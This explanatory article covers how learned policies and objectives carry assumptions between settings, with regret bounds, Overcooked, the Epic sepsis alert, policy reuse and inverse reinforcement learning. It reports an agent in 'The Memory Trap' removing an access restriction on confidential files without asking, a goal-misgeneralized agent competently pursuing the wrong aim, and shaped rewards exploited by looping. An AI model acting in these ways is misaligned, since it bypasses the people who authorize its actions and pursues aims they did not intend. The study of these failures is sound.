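# How learned policies and objectives carry assumptions from one setting into another

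## Policies, objectives and the settings they are learned in

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in intersections. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm the decision, and so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the confirmation requests date from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

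The fleet had grown to more than 2,500 vehicles in several cities by the time of the blackout, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The procedure depended on few cars sending requests at the same moment, whether or not anyone had written that down. Learned behaviour can also depend on unwritten facts, such as how quickly help arrives, how much a mistake costs, how long a task lasts and who the users are. When people reuse the behaviour elsewhere, those facts become assumptions. The source setting is the environment, data and purpose for which a policy or objective was learned or written. The target setting is the new environment or task in which it is reused.

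The blackout is an imperfect example for two reasons. Engineers wrote the procedure by hand, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the mobile network also went down that night, cutting cars off from the company. The article reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, and about 70 staff on duty at any time for the whole fleet. Neither Waymo nor CBS News says how many of the 63 stops came from the queue and how many from the lost connection.

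Starting over in every setting would avoid inherited assumptions, but it is usually impractical. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error on numerical rewards, takes many trials, and the early ones can be dangerous if the program controls a vehicle. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that current methods are often neither efficient nor safe enough to learn on the job without long training offline or in simulation. A policy trained in a simulator therefore has to change settings before it does any useful work. Gui (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, argues for transfer on commercial grounds, since robots that keep the preferences behind one task could join a processing line with new tasks without anyone programming them from scratch.

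### A decision problem and its parts

Researchers usually describe each setting as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions made in sequence, so that they can say exactly how two settings differ. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state and action. The examples below are simplified and involve an imagined car at a dark traffic signal. Waymo's own design may be quite different.

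| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The situations the system can be in | Signal lit or dark, positions of other traffic |
| Actions, A | What the system can do | Cross, wait, ask for confirmation |
| Transition law, T | The probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next | The chance that a reply arrives within the next second |
| Reward function, R | A score for states or actions | A small cost per second of delay, a large one for a collision |
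| Discount factor, γ | A number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count against present ones | The weight of a delay ten minutes from now |
| Horizon, H | The number of steps over which rewards count | The length of a trip |
| Starting states, D | The probability of beginning in each state | Where, and in what traffic, trips begin |

Papers group these parts differently. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists a discount factor but no horizon. Kirk and colleagues explain that a task with no fixed end normally needs one or the other, because otherwise the sum of its rewards may not exist. A discount factor γ acts as a soft horizon by giving later rewards less weight. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one at γ = 0.99 and less than 0.01% at γ = 0.9.

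A problem instance fixes all of its parts, so changing one probability in the transition law creates a different instance, even if the states, actions and reward function stay the same. Benchmarks for reinforcement learning are often families of instances. Procgen, for example, is a suite of arcade-style games that generates each level from a numbered seed. Researchers normally train a policy on 200 levels and then score it on the full range. Kirk and colleagues cite several studies in which policies did badly on slightly adjusted instances, and often failed just because the random seed was new.

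A setting is broader than the instance that models it. It includes the purpose of the work and the people it serves, which the seven parts may leave out, and the channels through which a system sees and acts. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) identify five components that can change between settings: the starting states, how observations reach the system, how its policy turns into actual actions, the transition law and the reward. In the benchmarks and small experiments they examined, the ranking of learning methods depended on which component changed, and no method was best under every change. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in how observations arrive or in how the policy turns into actions. A report that a policy "transfers well" is hard to interpret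 unless it specifies what the testers changed.

### Value and regret

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state:

π(a | s) = the probability of taking action a in state s

The value of a policy in a problem instance M is the total reward that following it brings on average, with later rewards discounted:

V(π, M) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

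Here E stands for an average over the starting states, the policy's own random choices and the chances in the transition law. If the instance has a horizon, the sum stops there. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds:

π*(M) = the policy π with the highest V(π, M)

Regret is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one for that setting:

Regret(π, M) = V(π*(M), M) − V(π, M)

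If M is the source setting and N the target, the loss from using M's best policy in N is Regret(π*(M), N). That policy has zero regret in M by definition, but this alone does not limit its regret in N.

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend comparing policies by their values under the true reward function. Counting the states in which two policies act differently would be a poor substitute because, as they point out, a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin a task, and two different policies may both be optimal.

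Regret can appear without any change to the policy or the reward function. Suppose that each second of delay loses 1 point, that crossing a dark intersection unaided loses 20 points on average because of the small chance of a collision, and that a confirmation from staff removes that risk. When staff reply in 5 seconds, asking loses only 5 points, so it is the best policy and has zero regret. When a queue stretches the wait to 120 seconds, asking loses 120 points while crossing unaided still loses 20, so the same policy has a regret of 100. The longer wait changes only the transition law, and the policy contains no record of the shorter wait that made asking the best choice.

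### What people reuse

People may reuse a finished policy in a new setting, train or plan afresh there from an existing objective, or apply a lesson drawn from past attempts. Policies, objectives and lessons differ in how much of the source setting they can carry over.

A learned policy can carry over assumptions about every part of the setting it was trained in. The best action depends on the transition law, the rewards, the discount factor and the horizon together, and a learning program gets most of its practice in the states it visits often during training. The policy contains the resulting choices but not the reasons for them. It can still remain useful after some changes to the setting, so Arora and Doshi's warning is too strong as a general rule. They warn that even a slight change, for example in how noisy the transitions are, will probably make a learned policy unusable because nobody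 can revise it in a straightforward way. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) derives conditions under which a near-optimal policy stays near-optimal. If the reward function is unchanged, the transition laws must be very similar in the states that matter. If the transition law is unchanged, the reward functions must be very similar, above all in states that the policy visits often. A large difference in states that the policy never reaches may have little effect on its performance.

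Keeping only the objective, usually as a reward function, lets the designer compute a new policy from the target's own transition law. Abbeel and Ng's way of writing value makes the division visible. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane, and the value of a policy then becomes

V(π) = w · μ(π)

where w lists how much each feature matters and μ(π) is the discounted amount of each feature that the policy produces on average. The transition law, the starting states and the discount factor all enter through μ. A designer who takes only w to a new road works out μ again for that road.

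Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Abbeel and Ng wrote that all of reinforcement learning presupposes this claim. Their example was motorway driving, where copying an expert's exact path is useless because the traffic is different each time, but the expert's preferences about distance, speed and lanes still apply. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* adds that standard methods can find the policy once the right reward function is known. Arora and Doshi describe a program that inferred a helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded behaviour. Engineers used the resulting reward function to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. This is good evidence that an inferred reward can produce skilled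 behaviour, but a weak test of whether the reward would work in a different setting.

The argument for portability also depends on having the right reward function, which people rarely have. A designer may have set a penalty based on a price or risk specific to the source setting, in which case w contains facts about that setting after all. Inferring the reward from behaviour does not solve the problem, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves, for a wide class of models of behaviour, that a reward inferred under one transition law or discount factor is not guaranteed to fit another, even a very close one.

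Lessons are the newest of the three and the least structured. A language-model agent, which uses tools as well as writing text, can keep notes from earlier attempts and read them before the next one. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), a model receives the task, the record of an attempt and its outcome, and rewrites a bullet list of advice that goes into the agent's next prompt. It is instructed to drop any bullet that the latest attempt proved wrong, which helps as long as the agent is retrying the same task. A bullet may state an aim, a step to take or a supposed fact about the environment, and the format doesn't require the model to record where the bullet applies.

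Such a note can carry over almost any part of the source setting. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, the agent replayed coordinates stored in its memory in 41 of 93 failed tests. It also replayed them in successful runs of one task, so replaying cannot fully explain the failures. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents learned how a tool behaved from their own earlier task, and the tool then changed. These agents carried over the old transition law and succeeded in only 46% of runs. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example involving stakes. In all ten runs, an agent that had a note about deleting a scratch file didn't ask anyone before removing a step that restricted access to confidential case files.

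### Losing skill and pursuing the wrong aim

A policy can do badly in a target setting because it has lost its skill there, or because it is skilfully pursuing an aim that no longer fits. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in the same agent. The agent trained in a simulated world of obstacles and coloured spheres, where it earned reward for visiting the spheres in a particular order and a companion bot always took the correct route. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the companion for one that took a wrong route, the agent steered competently around every obstacle and followed it, collecting repeated penalties even though it could observe them. It scored well below zero, whereas an agent that does nothing in that world, or moves at random, usually scores 0 or 1.

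Researchers call the upside-down case capability misgeneralization and the wrong-companion case goal misgeneralization. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues do not require the system to represent a goal internally. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) roughly match skill to a grasp of the transition law and aim to the reward function.

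Particular failures can be hard to classify as failures of aim or of ability. Shah and colleagues count a failure as one of aim only if the system could have done the intended task in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether a little extra tuning gets the system to do the task much faster than learning from scratch would. Langosco and colleagues instead compare how probable the observed behaviour is for an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it is for a policy not optimised for anything. They did this calculation in a small grid world and concede that one natural version of it is intractable in practice. For larger systems, classification still depends heavily on someone watching the behaviour and judging what it seems to be for.

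It is harder to notice that a policy has the wrong aim than that it has lost its skill. An onlooker can see an unskilled policy stall or blunder without knowing what it was supposed to achieve, but a policy with the wrong aim still acts competently. More testing in the source setting will not expose the wrong aim if it calls for the same actions there as the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels that separate the two aims, and the policy's regret becomes high in these. Someone therefore has to score the policy's behaviour in the target setting against the true reward. Shah and colleagues could do this because their simulated world had a reward function, but outside a simulation there may not be one.

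The cars in San Francisco could still handle dark signals, crossing more than 7,000 that day, and the confirmation step worked as its designers intended. People noticed the problem because stopped cars were blocking the road. A rule that only made each trip slightly slower might have stayed in place for years.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a wrong aim may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one causes only accidents. That ranking will not hold for every machine, since a heavy robot that loses its skill among people is also dangerous. The stronger reason for distinguishing the two failures is that fixing one can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of its environment. Improving that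 model should reduce failures of skill, but if the system's reward is biased, the same improvement makes it better at reaching the wrong result.

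## How a policy absorbs the numbers of its source setting

A delivery robot can take either of two routes between a warehouse and a shop. The short route costs 2 in time and energy, but with probability p the robot slips on it, which costs a further c. The long route always costs 6. The average cost of the short route is

2 + p × c

so it is the better choice whenever p × c is below 4. At the source site the floor is usually dry (p = 0.05) and a slip costs 20. The short route costs 3 on average, and a robot trained there learns to take it.

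The trained policy keeps this choice but none of the numbers behind it. An engineer could work out from the policy that p × c had been below 4, but that would also be true if the robot slipped on every trip and c were 3.

The table shows what happens when the robot moves to a new site. Replanning means measuring the slip probability there and recalculating the best route, while still counting a slip as 20.

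| Setting | p | c | Short route | Long route | Loss from the stored policy | Loss after replanning with c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source site | 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Damp floor | 0.15 | 20 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor | 0.4 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Fragile cargo | 0.05 | 100 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

On the damp floor the robot slips three times as often as before, but the old policy is still the best. On the wet floor the old policy loses 4 on every trip. Only the transition law has changed, so an engineer who kept the old costs and measured the new floor would correctly choose the long route.

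Fragile cargo changes the reward function but not the floor. The short route now costs 7, but a planner that still counts a slip as 20 estimates the cost at 3 and chooses that route again. Measuring the floor more carefully would not help. The loss is only 1 per trip with the numbers in this example, but cargo worth 1,000 would raise it to 46.

The discount factor can carry over in the same way. Suppose that the robot can pay 10 now for matting that saves 1 at every later step. The saving is worth

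γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 19 at γ = 0.95. A policy trained at 0.9 therefore leaves the matting alone, and in a setting where 0.95 is right it gives up a net gain of 9. Replanning repeats the mistake if the engineer keeps the old discount factor, even with every price and probability correct. A fixed horizon has a similar effect. Without discounting, the matting pays for itself only if more than ten later steps remain, so a policy learned for a short trial may be wrong for a permanent installation.

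### Limits on the loss from reuse

Mathematical bounds on regret show how much a reused policy could lose in the worst case. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for settings that differ only in their reward functions. If M is the source, N is the target, and the two reward functions differ by at most δ for any state and action, then

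Regret(π\*(M), N) ≤ 2δ / (1 − γ)

A short version of the argument starts with any fixed policy. Because the transition law and starting states are the same in M and N, the policy passes through the same states with the same probabilities in both. Its rewards differ by at most δ at each step, so its values in the two settings differ by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

Now take the best policy for N and score it in M instead. Its value falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), and in M it cannot beat π\*(M). Scoring π\*(M) in N then costs at most another δ/(1 − γ). In symbols:

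V(π\*(N), N) ≤ V(π\*(N), M) + δ/(1 − γ)
≤ V(π\*(M), M) + δ/(1 − γ)
≤ V(π\*(M), N) + 2δ/(1 − γ)

With δ = 1, the limit is 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99, so a small error in the reward can add up to a large loss if the task is long.

The actual loss is often much smaller than the limit. Fragile cargo raises the average cost of the short route by 4, so δ = 4, and the limit is 80 for a robot that makes the trip at every step with γ = 0.9. The short route started with a lead of 3 and the cost of the long route did not change, so the robot loses only 1 per trip, or 10 in total. The limit is higher because it must also cover the case where the two routes were tied at the source and the move made the chosen route 4 worse and the other route 4 better. No smaller multiple of δ would cover that case.

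The same reasoning works when the transition law changes and the rewards stay the same. Let ε be the largest amount of probability that the change moves from some next states to others, for any state and action. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. At each step there is then a chance of at most ε that the system lands somewhere different, and landing there can cost at most R/(1 − γ) over the rest of the task. A diversion can happen at every step, which brings in a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). The value of a fixed policy changes by at most γεR/(1 − γ)², and using this twice, as before, gives

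Regret(π\*(M), N) ≤ 2γεR / (1 − γ)²

With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 at γ = 0.9, where a policy could lose at most 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 198, although a policy could lose at most 100. So a change of one percentage point in the transition probabilities is enough to make the bound useless for a long task.

This bound is loose partly because it counts every diversion as a lasting disaster, whereas a robot that slips can usually get up and carry on. Both bounds also use the largest difference anywhere, including in states the policy never visits, and neither includes the margin by which the source policy won. For a single trip on the damp floor, the same argument gives a maximum loss of 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4, but the actual loss is zero. Using these bounds also requires knowing δ or ε, which is difficult in practice because people don't measure differences in assumptions they haven't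 noticed.

### Unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

When a task involves other people or machines, their behaviour is part of the learner's transition law, because their actions help determine the next state. Researchers often use Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, to study what happens when a learner's partner changes. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns each of them 20 points.

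The researchers trained some agents by self-play, in which the second cook is a copy of the agent, and others in small populations whose members trained together. They then paired each agent with a model fitted to recordings of human play. The kitchen and the scoring stayed the same, but both kinds of agent scored far lower than they had with the partners they had trained with.

Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the human model was a weaker cook. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another agent to play with the same human model they used for testing. Its score estimates the best any agent could do with that partner. The self-play agents scored well below that, and the gap is an estimate of their regret.

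Carroll and colleagues watched the games and suggested some reasons, which they present as speculation. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one. Human players used both, so an agent would wait for someone to deliver soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually played as if everyone would move in one direction during a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

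The researchers also tested a planning program, which is a closer parallel to replanning on the wet floor. A planner that assumed an ideal partner did badly with the human model, apparently because it planned for faster movement. It improved when given the exact model of its partner. With a slightly different model of human play, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse, in part because the researchers had made all the players deterministic to save computation. Replanning can adapt to a changed transition law only if the planner has a good enough description of the new one.

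Sixty people then played with the agents. An agent trained with a human model beat both the self-play and the population-trained agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the researchers suggest that people learned to work around the agents' habits. The researchers also removed 41 games, citing players who did nothing or were deliberately uncooperative. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

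Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go, even though those agents first meet humans after training. Carroll and colleagues argue that this is because an opponent's mistake helps the agent, whereas a partner's mistake hurts both players. In their example of a shared-reward game, an agent aims for a joint payoff of 8 but gets 1 when its partner makes the wrong move.

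Later work suggests that much of the loss comes from unfamiliar situations, and less from incompatible ways of working together. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents separately and paired them with one another. They then repeated the training, starting each game from a situation that had come up when two different agents played together. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself, so two agents had no chance to agree on shared habits.

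| Kitchen | With own copy | With other agents | With own copy, varied starts | With other agents, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, changing partners made almost no difference to the score, so relying on a familiar partner does not always reduce performance with a new one. Varied starts removed most of the gap in Forced Coordination and more than half of it in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, the score with unfamiliar partners doubled, but 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. Gessler and colleagues attribute the failures largely to poor coverage of possible states, which fits the results in some kitchens better than in others.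 All of their partners were AI agents, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss with human partners has the same cause.

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that training one agent on many kitchens might force it to learn more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the kitchens and the partners. Agents trained on a single kitchen with any of five existing methods failed on 100 new computer-generated layouts. The agent trained with both kinds of variety did best on those layouts. It also outscored the single-kitchen agents across the five standard kitchens, even though only they had trained on those kitchens. In games with 73 people, it averaged higher scores than the five other types of agent tested.

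The agent also adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but in a fuller pot if its partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup would start cooking. A policy trained with many partners can respond to its current partner's skill instead of assuming a fixed level, but this works only for the kinds of variation that training includes. In a simpler foraging game where both the environment and the partner were new, agents that had trained in varied environments but only with themselves scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent.

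### Alert thresholds and the Epic sepsis model

A rule that raises an alert whenever a score passes a fixed threshold is a very simple policy, and its usefulness depends on how common the condition is. Suppose that an alert catches 80% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who do not (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, the results at two levels of prevalence are:

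| Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 67% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 14% |

The test is equally accurate in both rows. As with the robot, whether it is worth using also depends on the reward for a correct alert and the penalty for a false one. If a correct alert gains 3 points and a false one loses 1, the rule gains 400 points at 20% prevalence and loses 50 at 2%. A hospital could correct for the new prevalence by raising the threshold. That correction would not help a hospital where prevalence is still 20% but a false alert loses 7 points, perhaps because staff are already overstretched. The original rule loses 80 points there, and the hospital would need to know the new penalty to set a better threshold.

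A widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, shows how much this can matter. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that several outside studies found that version poor at separating patients with sepsis from the rest, with results that differed from the company's own validation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the model in outside tests. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

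One possible reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the model's scores depended partly on how quickly doctors at the source hospitals acted. Wong and colleagues also mention limited generalisability and non-clinical outcome labels.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits at four systems that had tuned it. They set the alert threshold separately at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

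| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score (0–100) | AUROC | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, which the second version roughly matched or exceeded. It also outperformed the first version at all four systems. Because of the local tuning, the study cannot show how well an unchanged model would have transferred.

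Even after tuning, no single threshold suited every system. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases and would have missed more of them with Emory's threshold of 37. Prevalence does not fully explain the differences. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which should have made Michigan's alerts more reliable, but a smaller share of them were right. The alert flagged 17% of visits without sepsis at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth. The right threshold can therefore depend on a hospital's patients without the disease as well as on how many patients have it.

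Staff workload was high at every system. When the model predicted sepsis within the next four hours, staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model locally and silence repeated alerts. Epic says more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Choosing among stored policies by their results

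Reusing a policy can be worse than learning from scratch if it slows learning in the new setting or leads to a poorer final policy. Researchers call this negative transfer. Policy-reuse algorithms try to avoid it by keeping several old policies and testing them in the new setting.

One early method is probabilistic policy reuse, which Barreto and colleagues describe and use for comparison. The algorithm works in four steps:

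1. It keeps a score for each policy, equal to the average reward that the policy has collected in the target so far.
2. Before each attempt at the task, it picks a policy with probability proportional to e^(τ × score), where a larger τ favours high scorers more strongly.
3. If it has picked an old policy, it follows that policy for some of the steps and a new, still-learning policy for the rest.
4. It updates the score and continues to train the new policy.

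Leaving aside the new policy, suppose the robot has one stored policy for each route. On the wet floor, the short route's score settles near −10 and the long route's near −6. With τ = 1, the algorithm then picks the short route only about 2% of the time. It doesn't need to measure the floor or work out why the route it used to pick most often has become worse.

Barreto and colleagues tested this method and one of their own on 250 navigation tasks that differed only in the rewards for picking up objects. The first method roughly doubled the average return of an agent that learned each task from scratch, and theirs more than doubled the first method's return. In each state, their method estimates how much reward the agent would collect under the new reward function by taking each action and then following each stored policy. It takes the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are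 exact, the result is at least as good as every stored policy. The distance between the new task's reward weights and those of the most similar old task also limits how far the result can fall short of the best possible policy. These guarantees assume that the transition law has not changed.

Other methods allow for changes in the transition law and offer some protection when none of the old policies is useful. In *Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer*, Mahmud, Hawasly and colleagues (2013) treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find out which of several slot machines pays best. Each old policy is one machine, and learning from scratch is another. Their algorithm is guaranteed never to do much worse than learning from scratch. Testing many policies wastes time, so they group old settings and keep one policy per group. They measure the distance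 between two settings by the regret of reuse, which depends on how well the best policy for one performs in the other.

An old policy may also be useful for only part of a task. *Context-Aware Policy Reuse* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2019) learns which policy to follow in each state and when to stop. It also includes trivial policies, each of which always takes the same action, so that the best target policy remains reachable even if the old ones are no help. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy Transfer* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) trains a new policy partly by imitating whichever old one currently seems most useful, and reduces the imitation when it stops helping. *IOB* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) chooses the old policy with the largest immediate improvement according to value estimates learned in the target. Because those estimates may be inaccurate early in training,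 it uses the lowest of four estimates.

All of these methods judge the old policies by rewards collected or predicted in the target. This protects against policies that perform badly by the target's reward function, but not against errors in that function. Suppose the cargo is fragile but the designer has left the cost of a slip at 20. The recorded scores will be about −3 for the short route and −6 for the long one, and probabilistic policy reuse with τ = 1 will pick the short route about 95% of the time. With the true cost of 100, the scores would be about −7 and −6, and it would pick the short route about 27% of the time. More trials make the recorded averages more precise, but they don't correct the cost of a slip. The correct cost has to come from another source, such as the owner of the cargo or choices people have made about similar goods.

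## Objectives inferred from behaviour and preferences

An experienced operator's choice between the two delivery routes suggests how serious a slip would be. Inverse reinforcement learning applies this idea to whole tasks. An expert demonstrates the task, and a program searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is the best or nearly the best. A common method repeatedly computes the best policy for its current estimate of the reward, then raises the reward for whatever the expert does more often than that policy and lowers it for whatever the expert does less often.

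The demonstrations never fully determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert, and many other rewards remain after such trivial ones are ruled out. If an expert always takes the short route when the robot slips on 5% of trips, this shows only that 0.05 × c is below 4, where c is the penalty for a slip, so the penalty could be anything up to 80. Penalties of 20 and 70 both favour the short route on this floor, but on the damp floor, where the robot slips on 15% of trips, a penalty of 70 favours the long route.

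Experts who sometimes take the worse option reveal more about their objectives than experts who never do. Researchers often assume that an expert takes each action with probability proportional to e^(value / τ), where the value includes later rewards and a larger τ means more random choices. Small mistakes are then more common than larger ones. With τ = 1, an expert who faces a penalty of 3 on the short route and 6 on the other takes the short route about 95% of the time, and a program with data on enough trips could calculate the difference of 3 from that percentage. It still couldn't determine how much of the short route's penalty came from slips.

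### Potential shaping

The best-known source of this ambiguity came out of work on extra rewards. Designers often add these to help a program learn faster, but they can change which policy is best. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an agent that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at a goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, one step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent does best by going back and forth for ever. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

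Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

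Each potential after Φ(s₀) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the path stops after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left over, but it shrinks to zero as n grows. The value of every policy from s₀ therefore falls by Φ(s₀), and the best policy remains the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason. In the example, potentials that rise by 3 with each state closer to the goal would give a reward of 2 for a step forward and −4 for a step back. The total reward for a round trip is then −2, as it was before the designer changed anything.

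Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless one knows more about the decision problem, the only other change to the rewards that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy is multiplying them all by a positive number.

The terms cancel along each path, whatever its probability, so a shaping term of this form is harmless under any transition law. It can do harm, however, when the discount factor changes. If someone learns the reward at γ and reuses it at γ′, each visit to a state s after the start adds a reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s), discounted as if it arrived one step earlier. Moving from 0.9 to 0.95 adds −0.05Φ(s), a small penalty for every such visit to a state with high potential.

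### How the transition law gets into the reward

Many methods learn a reward for each state and action and leave out the next state. A shaping term can then enter only as an average over the next states:

f(s, a) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The source transition law T is now part of the reward function. In the source setting this does no harm, because the average has the same effect on every policy's value as the original term. In a target setting with transition law T′, the terms would cancel only if the average used T′. The mismatch remains as a false reward:

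γ Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T′(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′)

Suppose the robot receives the penalty of 20 for a slip when it gets up from the floor. If lying on the floor has a potential of −20, every other state has a potential of 0, and we ignore discounting for a single trip, shaping moves the penalty from getting up to slipping.

| Reward function | Short route, no slip | Short route, slip | Getting up | Cost of short route at p = 0.05 | Cost of short route at p = 0.4 |
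|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −2 | −2 | −20 | 3 | 10 |
| Shaped, by next state | −2 | −22 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Shaped, then averaged | −3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The long route has a cost of 6 throughout. On the wet floor, where p = 0.4, the averaged version still wrongly assigns the short route a lower cost, even if the planner has measured the floor perfectly. Demonstrations from the source site could not have exposed this error, because the robot has only one available action once it is on the floor.

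Keeping the next state in the reward function avoids the averaging but creates a different ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue what various kinds of data leave open even in unlimited supply. An expert's choices depend on the average reward of each action, so a program can move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the fit. If a safe trip on the short route scores x and a trip with a slip scores y, every pair with

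0.95x + 0.05y = −3

fits the expert equally well. The true pair is −2 and −22. The pair −4 and +16 fits too, and on the wet floor it makes the short route look as if it earns 4 points.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom has no limit. Take any two transition laws and pick any average reward for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. Some reward function gives those actions that average and still fits the source data perfectly. This result describes the worst case. A program designed to favour small or simple rewards will probably not infer that slipping earns 16 points, but then whether the transfer succeeds depends on that design choice, not on anything the expert did.

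### A reward with the wrong sign

Observing a second expert with the same aims but under a different transition law can rule out some of these alternatives. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much this helps. They call a reward ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, under each law, the best policy for that reward is at most ε worse than the best policy for the expert's true reward, as measured by the true reward. They assume that rewards depend on states and actions and that experts choose with some randomness, as described above.

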